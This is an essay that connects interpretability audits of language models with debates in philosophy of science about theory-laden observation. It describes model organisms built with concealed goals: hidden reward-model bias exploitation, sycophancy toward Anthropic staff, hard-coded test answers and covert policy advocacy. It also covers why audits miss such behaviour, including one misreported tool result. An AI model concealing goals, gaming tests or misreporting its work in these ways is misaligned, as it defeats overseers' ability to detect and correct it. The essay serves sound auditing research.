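# How investigator expectations shape what interpretability audits of AI systems can discover

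## What an interpretability audit is and where the auditor's expectations enter

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal states, often alongside its behaviour, to look for undesired goals, beliefs or tendencies. Most audits concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. Auditors most want to catch dangerous cognition, meaning internal processing that plans, drives or conceals harmful behaviour, which may not show in what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team at the AI developer Anthropic has turned towards present-day safety work partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

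However, a model's internal states are not labeled dangerous or harmless, so the auditor, whether a person or an AI agent, has to decide what to look for and where. The auditor starts with some picture of what a dangerous model would be like, and that picture can direct the audit toward a real problem or away from one.

### One audit, from question to verdict

An auditor might want to know whether a hidden goal explains a chatbot's odd habits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of this sort on a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. This version was a model organism, meaning that researchers had deliberately given it a known flaw to test detection methods. Its training texts included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward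 models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, search the training data or use tools that read the target's internal states. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for something like a recipe, received a response that included chocolate, and applied one of these tools across the response. The tool's output described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The agent included this in its report, which a third model graded against a fixed rubric. To succeed, the report had to establish that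 the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, so a list of strange habits was not enough.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found a planted flaw 12% to 15% of the time with the best tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Because the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, they could tell that most runs failed. Auditors of a new model have no known answer to check against.

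### The auditor's tools

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Different layers can carry different information about the same text, so an auditor who examines only one layer may miss information in the others.

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one concept named in advance. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example with three numbers instead of the thousands in a real activation, a "deception" probe with weights (0.5, 1, 0.5) gives the activation (2, −1, 3) a score of (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (0.5 × 3) = 1.5. If the threshold is 1, the probe flags the text. The activation (5, −1, 0) gets the same score, since 2.5 − 1 + 0 = 1.5, so this probe cannot distinguish the two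 activations, whatever effect their difference has on the model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation as a few active features from a large learned list. In the standard form that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, an encoder computes the feature strengths from the activation $x$ as $z = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$, a weighted sum of learned directions. The features have no names until people or models label them, typically by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active.

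An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer an investigator's questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models that lead users towards a secret word without ever stating it. When asked a direct question about the activations, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

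A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that helped in the chocolate case, consists of two models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The auditor does not have to ask a question, but the text can contain made-up details.

To steer a model, an investigator adds a chosen direction to its activations, or subtracts it, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when an added statement suggested that the user intended harm. Steering against a single feature connected with refusal raised accuracy to 93%, which is decent but preliminary evidence that the feature helps to cause the wrong answers.

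### Where expectations enter

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when the observation, or its description, depends on what the observer already believes. In an audit, much of this dependence is easy to locate because it comes from choices that someone has to make.

Expectations first enter through the threat that the auditor imagines. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours and set an AI agent to audit them. In some runs the agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated tester whose default instructions lean towards high-stakes sabotage. The agent found a covert concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. It did better with the summaries on models that defer to users who are wrong, succeeding in 41 runs rather than 17. The imagined threat had shifted the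 search, and the overall success rate was lower with the summaries (30.9% against 35.5%). Scoring schemes can narrow an audit in the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 on named dimensions. One dimension was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it is being tested, and 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher on it. The judge would not have scored a tendency that nobody had listed as a dimension.

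The choice of prompts also matters, because an activation exists only for text that somebody runs through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues took the activations for their SAE and oracle tools from 50 generic investigation prompts. One of their models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools for internal states helped the agent find this behaviour, plausibly because generic prompts seldom trigger it. The agent was helped by a tool that made the target model write the user's side of the conversation. The target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

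What an audit finds can depend on which layer the auditor reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the target's activations just before the midpoint of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs that they trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not reward models, and so missed what the biases had in common. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such work to guide this choice. Researchers also reuse earlier choices of layer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the same layers as a previous paper and reports the highest score among them.

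The auditor's choice of tool also determines which concepts can show up. In the hidden-goal audit, the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably improve the agents' results. A more specialised tool can even be worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles given extra training on the model under suspicion could no longer detect the word that the model was hiding, while an ordinary oracle could still recover it.

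Someone still has to label a tool's output and decide what the label implies. One AuditBench model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a clue, but the agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles. When researchers do the labelling, they have to choose a criterion for what counts. In measuring evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science test for AI models) but not one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97%. This agreement is good evidence that the grader applies their criterion consistently, but weaker evidence that the criterion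 is right.

Auditors can read only a minority of transcripts closely. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens is impractical, and the auditor has to pick sections. For the Petri runs, Sheshadri and colleagues kept the 50 transcripts per model with the highest combined scores for "concerning" and "bizarreness". This selection would tend to exclude a harmful habit that looks ordinary. Human reading also shaped the verdicts in the hidden-goal audit, where two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader matched their judgement.

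Finally, someone or something has to decide when the audit ends. The AuditBench agent works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is correct. In the hidden-goal audit, a run ended when the agent submitted its report, so an agent that accepted its first plausible explanation as the answer would have stopped there.

### Missing a danger and reporting one that is absent

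These choices can lead an audit to miss a danger that is present or to report one that is not. Sensitivity measures the first kind of error. It is the probability that an audit flags a given kind of problem when it is present. On an AuditBench model that argues against AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Its sensitivity to this behaviour in this model therefore rose from about 6% to 50% with the SAE and 88% with the activation oracle.

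An auditor's methods can also produce false reports. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes oracles that often give answers too vague to be wrong, and that confidently invent details when an investigator presses for specifics. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

A single rule can cause both kinds of error. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them showed awareness. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a transcript would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of being falsely flagged. The actual rate must have been far lower, since the method flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both conversations about designing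 evaluations. But 50 tokens were too few for a test in which the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer. In that test, the method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the relevant passage was only a small part.

False positives can also cause an auditor to miss real behaviour. Agents that heard false confessions from honesty-steered models investigated them, which left less effort for finding the models' actual behaviour. Their success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for agents without honesty steering.

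### Three kinds of target

How much harm an expectation does depends on what there is to find. Expectations mostly help when the auditor is looking for a known concept in a known place, such as reward-model bias at a layer where earlier researchers have seen it. Using a probe or a pointed question takes little effort, and the auditor has a fair idea of what a positive result would look like.

An auditor can also miss a known concept because it is in an unexpected place. In the hidden-goal audit, some agents could search all of the target's training data, while others could search only the early part, which contained the documents about the Oxford paper. The agents with less data did better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, since agents that had the later data mainly searched there. Agents without it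 often searched for terms like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The general remedy for this kind of failure is to search more layers, tokens and training data for the same concept.

Running a deception probe on every layer and every token will not find a concept that nobody listed. The case closest to a success with an unlisted concept involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations indicated that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what they could have asked a supervised tool, such as an oracle, to reach the same observation.

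But they had a reply in Russian to start from. A model with a dangerous tendency might show nothing so odd, leaving the auditor with no concept to look for and no transcript that needed explaining. The hardest question about the method is whether an audit that starts from hypotheses can find such a danger other than by luck.

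## Hanson and Kuhn on whether observation depends on theory

An auditor who could see only what they already believed in would never find an unanticipated danger. Philosophers of science have asked since the late 1950s whether scientists' observations are limited in a similar way. On an older view, scientists with rival theories make the same observations and differ only in how they interpret them, so observation can settle their disputes. If theories also shape the observations, each side may keep finding its own theory confirmed.

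### Two astronomers at dawn

In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler on a hill at dawn. Tycho believes that the sun moves around a stationary earth, while Kepler believes that the earth moves and the sun stands still. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing in the east.

One reason to say that both men see the same thing is that the same light enters their eyes and forms the same image on their retinas. Hanson answers that a retinal image is only a physical state, while seeing is an experience. A drunk or distracted person can have the image and still not see the sun. A better reason is that both men are aware of a bright yellow-white disc between a patch of blue and a patch of green, and could draw identical sketches of it. So perhaps they have the same visual data but interpret it differently.

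Hanson argues against this using drawings that people can see in more than one way. A line drawing of a cube looks like a box from below and then suddenly like a box from above, though no line has moved. Interpreting takes time, so the historian Herodotus was at some point halfway through interpreting the Persian wars, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting the drawing as a box from above. Since the viewer performs no separate act of interpretation, Hanson concludes that the seeing itself changes. The visual elements become organised differently, and their organisation is not an extra element of the picture, just as a plot is not an extra detail of a story.

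Hanson separates two aspects of seeing. "Seeing as" is seeing something as a certain kind of thing. Readers see the same few lines as a bird when they appear among drawings of birds, and as an antelope when they appear among drawings of antelopes. "Seeing that" connects what people see to what they know, and the phrase has to be followed by a full sentence. To see a glass cube is to see that it has six faces and that it will not vanish when one blinks. At dawn, Tycho sees that the sun is beginning its daily circuit of the earth, while Kepler sees that the earth is turning him back towards the sun. A physicist looking at an X-ray tube sees that its target will get very hot, but a baby does not.

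Hanson's position is more careful than the slogan that people see what they believe. He insists that Tycho and Kepler also see the same thing in an ordinary sense, since both are looking at the sun, and that they share a good deal of knowledge about it. He also admits that the sun does not flip back and forth like the cube. The drawings show that people can see one pattern in two ways without any difference in the visual data. They do not show whether an astronomical theory can have the same effect, and much of Hanson's case that it can rests on how people use the word "see".

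### Paradigms and trick playing cards

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) looks for the influence of theory in the history of science. Scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which is a body of theories, standard procedures and instruments that they take for granted while they solve puzzles. They are not trying to discover anything new. A discovery begins when someone notices an anomaly, meaning a result that violates the expectations that come with the paradigm. It ends when scientists have adjusted the paradigm so that they would expect the result.

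In 1895, for instance, the physicist Wilhelm Roentgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. He needed seven weeks of further experiments to establish that he had found a new kind of radiation, X-rays. At least one other investigator had already seen the glow without discovering X-rays.

The history of Uranus is similar. According to *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a later chapter of the same book, astronomers recorded a star in positions that Uranus must have occupied on at least 17 occasions between 1690 and 1781. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noting that it moved. Twelve years later William Herschel, who had a better telescope, noticed that it had a visible disc, which is unusual for a star. He looked further, found that it moved, and announced a comet. Another astronomer,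 Lexell, suggested that it was a planet only after months of failed attempts to fit a comet's orbit. Astronomers were then prepared to find more planets, and they identified 20 small ones in the first half of the nineteenth century using standard instruments.

Kuhn uses a psychological experiment to suggest that expectation works like this in perception generally. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one after another. Between one and four were trick cards with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The students saw each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times at each of a series of longer exposures up to one second, and after each exposure they reported what they had seen. A card counted as recognised after two correct answers in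 a row.

On average the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7% of the trick cards by one second. All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, for example by calling a red six of spades either the six of spades or the six of hearts. Some stuck to such an answer for more than 50 exposures. Half saw compromise colours, such as purple or "rusty black", in red trick cards, compared with 15% for normal red cards. Sixteen had moments of confusion when they could no longer make out parts of the card they should have been able to see.

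Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had some experience with them. Those who had seen no cards at all needed 360 milliseconds to recognise their first trick card, 230 for the next one, and 84 after two or three. Bruner and Postman concede that their design does not cleanly separate familiarity with trick cards from practice at the task. But students who had practised only on normal cards did no better on their first trick card (420 milliseconds), so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. These figures are too high to give an ordinary average of 114 milliseconds, so that number was presumably calculated differently. The downward trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

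The experiment is weaker support than its fame suggests. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists only one for *On the Perception of Incongruity*, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It describes the outcome as mixed and the findings as inconsistent with the idea that people resist incongruity. Students who glimpsed a card for a fiftieth of a second may also have been reporting a sensible guess rather than an altered experience, although their reports of purple spades are harder to explain this way. Kuhn himself says that such experiments can only be suggestive about scientists. An experimenter knows which card was shown and can tell the student, whereas nobody could tell astronomers before 1781 that the star they saw was a planet.

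### Four claims and one invented feature

These examples support at least four different claims. A theory could affect what people perceive, what their words for observations mean, what they pay attention to, or what they think a measurement measures. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

A hypothetical audit illustrates the differences. Suppose an SAE has learned a feature that is still unlabeled. An auditor worried about dishonest models pulls up the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, finds that somebody lies in 18 of them, and labels the feature "deception". How much of this result came from the auditor's expectations?

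### Whether beliefs change perception

The argument that theory affects what people perceive starts from the fact that the light reaching the eye fits many possible scenes. The mind has to settle on one, and it uses background knowledge to do so. If that knowledge includes a person's scientific theories, people with different theories will perceive different things.

Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, accepts all of this except the assumption that the knowledge perception uses includes scientific theories. His main evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line ending in arrow tails looks longer than an equally long line ending in arrowheads. On the usual explanation, the visual system treats the figures as corners in three dimensions and corrects for distance, so background knowledge does play a part. But people who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see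 one as longer. Fodor concludes that perception draws on a small, fixed set of assumptions and has no access to most of what a person believes, a property he calls encapsulation.

Encapsulation applies to how things look, not to what people conclude. Nobody who knows the illusion believes the lines differ in length. Fodor uses this separation to explain how scientists can see that an experiment has gone against a theory they like.

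Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replies that an assumption does not become neutral just because everyone is born with it. If all humans share an inborn bias, they will agree with one another and may all be wrong. He also doubts that perception is closed, because practice can change it. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are badly disoriented at first, but after about a week of ordinary activity the world reportedly looks upright again. Knowing about the lenses does not produce this change. He holds that what a scientist sees changes through long training, as when a musician learns to hear which chord is playing, and that nobody had ever claimed that simply adopting a belief would change it.

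In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor answers that the built-in assumptions concern matters like how solid objects project onto the retina, so they favour neither side in almost any scientific dispute. He explains adaptation to the lenses by pointing out that growing animals constantly have to readjust the link between eye and hand. Subjects wheeled around passively, with no chance to handle things, hardly adapt at all. Churchland would need an example of someone whose visual field changed because they learned physics, and he offers none. Fodor grants that nobody yet knows the effects of long training.

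Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, distinguish two levels of this debate, perceptual experience and perceptual judgement. That seems right, and it explains why both philosophers can look convincing. The illusion is good evidence that a recently acquired belief does not change how things look to someone. But it is no evidence about the judgements people make on the spot, which Churchland argues would still vary with their concepts even if experience were completely fixed.

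In the invented audit, an auditor who expects deception and one who does not would see the same words on the screen. Fodor discusses a very similar case, and argues that a listener can observe that a sentence contains a particular word but must infer that the speaker meant to deceive John. So the label "deception" is a judgement about the passages and has little to do with altered perception. This conclusion covers only human auditors. A language model that audits another model processes the passages together with its instructions, and evidence from human vision gives no reason to think that the instructions do not affect how it reads the passages.

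### What the word "deception" means

Churchland has a separate argument about meaning. Every judgement applies a concept, and a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts and general beliefs. Such a network is already a theory, if only about what sorts of things there are, so every observation judgement presupposes some theory.

He illustrates this with an imaginary society whose members believe in caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat consisted of. When they touch a simmering kettle, they immediately judge that it has a high caloric pressure, just as other people judge that it is hot. They make this judgment without any conscious inference, yet it relies on a false theory.

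Fodor rejects the premise that a word's meaning depends on a network of beliefs. He argues that the word "white" may get its meaning from its connection with white things, whatever else the speaker believes about colour. In his rejoinder he adds that the caloric story shows only that people with different beliefs describe their experiences differently, which he says he never denied.

In an audit, however, a difference in description can change the result, because the auditor's finding is a description. Suppose that three of the 18 lies are bluffs in poker games. One auditor counts a bluff as deception because it is meant to produce a false belief. Another does not, because the players have all agreed to a game that includes bluffing. The second auditor finds deception in 15 passages rather than 18, though both have read every word. They could follow Fodor's suggestion and let "the deception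 feature" refer to whatever property of a text makes the feature active. The name would then not depend on their theories of deception, but readers would learn no more from it than from a serial number, and it would still be an open question whether the property is deception.

### Where the auditor looks

The claim about attention is the least controversial of the four. Nobody can examine everything, so people examine what seems relevant, which depends partly on their theories. Hanson remarks that people rarely notice the spaces between the leaves of a tree. Kuhn gives the more consequential example of chemists in the 1930s who bombarded uranium. They expected to produce elements close to it in weight, so they chose chemical tests aimed mainly at those. Some of the uranium was in fact splitting into much lighter elements, including barium. Almost five years of repeated investigation passed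 before chemists reported that the evidence pointed to barium, and even then they hesitated to accept it.

The main objection is that choosing where to look does not determine what one finds there. Fodor describes attention as a "wild card" for his account, but he thinks that normal observers who attend to the same thing will probably see the same thing, and that scientists can agree on what to attend to. If so, others can correct a biased search by looking elsewhere.

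This fits the invented feature well. The auditor read the 20 passages with the highest activations, but the feature might also be weakly active on 10,000 others. Suppose a colleague draws 200 of those at random and finds a lie in 30. The label fits 90% of the top passages but only 15% of the sample, so it poorly describes most of what the feature responds to. The auditor did not misread anything, and the correction took only an afternoon. But an auditor who expected deception and had just found it had little reason to think of taking a random sample.

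### What the activation measures

Hanson borrows an example from the physicist Pierre Duhem. A visitor to a laboratory watches a physicist follow a spot of light that a mirror on a swinging iron bar reflects onto a scale. When the visitor asks what he is doing, the physicist replies that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire. The visitor has seen the same spot of light but cannot connect it with resistance without some theory of electricity.

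The theory was correct in that case, but Kuhn also describes a case in which a standard test misled its users. In the 1770s the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both produced oxygen and tested it with the usual test for "the goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Chemists had learned from experience to expect one volume to remain from ordinary air and more from any other gas. Oxygen left about one volume, so both men took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. The standard recipe had not contained enough nitric oxide to use up the gas. By relying on it, chemists had assumed without noticing that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

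Fodor grants this kind of dependence on theory. He says psychologists speak of observing reaction times as long as nobody doubts the clock. The best reply to the claim is that researchers can still test an assumption built into an instrument. No experiment can test all of its own assumptions, but a different experiment can test some of them, as Priestley's did when he changed the proportions.

Of the four claims, this one should worry auditors most. The evidence for the label "deception" is that the feature is active on passages in which people lie. To use the feature as an alarm, the auditor has to assume that it is also active when the model itself is deceiving a user. But a model might well represent reading about lies differently from telling them. If it does, the feature will stay inactive while the model deceives someone, and the auditor will take the low activation as a sign of honesty,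 much as Priestley took one volume of gas as a sign of air. A larger sample of passages would not reveal the mistake, because those passages would also be about other people's lies. The auditor would need transcripts in which the model itself deceives someone, or could steer the model with the feature and see whether its honesty changes. Steering is a check in the spirit of the philosopher Ian Hacking, who trusted intervention more than observation.

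### Whether an auditor can still be surprised

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a reason to think that an audit can return more than the auditor put into it, even though the auditor's beliefs affect the label, the choice of passages and the meaning of the activation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network through the causal mechanisms inside it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is something real to find. A network that handles new inputs well has learned some structure from its training data, and that structure produces its answers. They call an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation".

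In their terms, an investigator's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. For inputs from some set $D$, the activations $s_i$ that the explanation implies at each layer $i$ should closely match the activations $x_i$ that the model computes. This is stricter than requiring the same final outputs, since two procedures can reach the same answer by different steps.

The interpreter's concepts and purposes still matter. Someone has to choose $D$, and an explanation can be faithful on one set of inputs but not on another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat an explanation as a compression of the data that helps someone understand it, so what counts as an explanation seems to depend partly on who has to understand it. They acknowledge that their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn, is a conjecture.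 If it is false for some dangerous process, auditors may lack the concepts to describe what they have found. But once investigators have committed to an explanation and a set of inputs, their beliefs don't affect whether $s_i$ matches $x_i$.

Kuhn calls this kind of mismatch an anomaly, and he argues that expectations make anomalies visible: "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm." Roentgen was surprised by the glowing screen because he knew where a screen ought to glow. More exact expectations let a scientist detect smaller departures from them. Hanson's theory of seeing also allows for this. On his theory, to see something as an X-ray tube is to expect certain behaviour from it, and an observer who doesn't find that behaviour may no longer be able to see it as an ordinary X-ray tube.

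An auditor who accepts the label "deception" for a feature should expect it to be inactive on a passage where nobody lies but a night nurse does not know what the day nurse did. Strong activity there would be an anomaly, and it might lead the auditor to a better label, such as "one person knows something that another does not", which would also cover lies. An auditor who had settled for the label "social situations" would have noticed nothing odd, because that label fits almost any passage about people.

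So a hypothesis can lead an auditor to something that the hypothesis did not contain. But an auditor can be surprised only if they expected something else. Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies stood out because everyone expects an English answer to an English question, whereas few people have any expectation about most of the features in an SAE. People can also see an anomaly and do nothing with it, like the investigator who saw the glow before Roentgen, or misdescribe it, as Herschel did. Astronomers discovered Herschel's mistake because they could calculate how a comet should move, and the new object moved differently. An auditor can seldom predict so precisely how active a feature should be, so it is easy to dismiss a reading that doesn't fit as noise.

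## Hacking on instruments and intervention

An auditor who dismisses a strange reading as noise is sometimes right. Every instrument produces artefacts, results that come from the instrument and not from the thing under study, and a surprising result is weak evidence until the auditor can rule them out. Ian Hacking addressed this problem in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). In its chapter *Experiment*, he complains that philosophers of science constantly discuss theories and say almost nothing about experiments. He cites Francis Bacon's teaching that people must manipulate nature, or "twist the lion's tail", as well as observe it.

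Three of Hacking's arguments are relevant to audits. People can experiment on something without having a theory of it. If they can manipulate a thing, they have grounds for believing it exists. When instruments that work on different physical principles give the same result, that result is unlikely to be an artefact.

### Dots in blood platelets

In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes his first experience in a laboratory. Low-powered electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets. Biologists called them dense bodies, which meant only that they were dense to electrons and showed up without staining. Biologists guessed that the dots might be important because they moved and changed as cells developed or fell ill. But the dots might have been artifacts of the electron microscope, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were.

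For the test, the researchers fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them under the electron microscope. They then prepared the slices with the most striking patterns of dots for a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that stained material re-emits. The letters let them find the same part of the same cell again, in a square such as P. The dots had exactly the same arrangement in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes of examining them Skaer knew he had been wrong.

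Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both processes kept producing the same false pattern. Later biology supports his argument. The Cell Image Library describes the bodies as granules that contain serotonin, other substances, and calcium, which makes them opaque to electrons.

Hacking makes a similar argument about the grid. Its makers draw a large, lettered version in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew. Because people made the grid to have that structure, they can check a microscope against a known answer. Auditors use model organisms to check their methods in the same way.

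### Experimenting without a theory

Hanson would say that what a biologist sees through a microscope depends on theory. Hacking accepts that people need theory to build a microscope but denies that they need it to use one. Few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. They learn to tell structures from artefacts by practice, for example by dissecting a fruit fly under the lens. Nobody understood how microscopes form images until Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873, but people had already rightly believed much of what they saw through them. In another of Hacking's examples, scientists explained a microscope's pictures of molecules first by absorption and later by diffraction, but trusted the pictures throughout.

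Skaer did not need to know what dense bodies were to find out that they were real. This is encouraging for auditors, since nobody has a complete theory of how a language model works. But practice can take a long time to correct a mistake. In Hacking's history, microscopists were still seriously debating in the 1860s whether certain globules, which were artefacts, were part of living tissue.

Hacking adds a condition that auditors may find hard to meet. He says that any theory a microscope relies on, such as optics, is "entirely independent of the cells or crystals being studied". The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, by contrast, contains assumptions about the language models it is used to study. To prepare it for training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, with instructions to describe what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". The instrument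 therefore started from one language model's guesses about how language models think. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text rather than chats. Later training, which rewards the NLA for rebuilding activations accurately, may have removed some of the bias, but they did not study this carefully.

### Spraying electrons

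Hacking's argument from manipulation also begins with the microscope. A biologist injecting fluid into one part of a cell can watch the glass needle pierce the cell wall and the fluid ooze out of it. The biologist is then much more confident that the part is where the image shows it.

Hacking's best-known example is an experiment that looked for free quarks, particles with a charge one third or two thirds the size of an electron's. The physicists suspended a ball of superconducting niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge. If the charge passed from negative to positive at one third of a unit rather than at zero, there was a free quark on the ball. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, a friend told him that they sprayed the ball with positrons or electrons. He concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real."

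The spraying was a reason to believe in the electrons and positrons that the physicists used as tools, but not in the free quarks they were still looking for. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), Hacking says that the electron stopped being hypothetical once people could use it systematically to manipulate other parts of nature. This standard is demanding because one successful manipulation is not systematic use.

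### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues manipulated Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. They asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Earlier researchers had found that the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 considers its rhyme before starting the second line. The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus 4.6 does the same.

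To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The NLA turned both versions back into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original from the edited one to get a direction $\Delta$. They added this direction to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

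The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in about equal numbers. The edit succeeded in roughly half of attempts. Some of the other poems were garbled, with endings like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

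Because of the subtraction, the experiment is evidence only for the part of the explanation about the rabbit. The explanation also contained false, invented lines of verse, but these were mostly the same in both versions and so would largely have cancelled out.

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text, but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan might matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be rebuilt imperfectly.

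The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the successes may also have come from the added direction making that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment is less open to this explanation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and steered the model with the difference at a single token. Odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

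That edit contains no particular answer, so its effect is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used in choosing. But the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The direction might also favour odd numbers for some unrelated reason. It would help to run the reverse test, with a reward for odd numbers and a user who asks for an even one. If the explanation is right, the same kind of edit should then produce more even answers.

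### A wrong answer from a calculator

The NLA paper also contains a case closer to Skaer's comparison of pictures. Testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception about what the tool had returned.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point, rather than planning to deceive.

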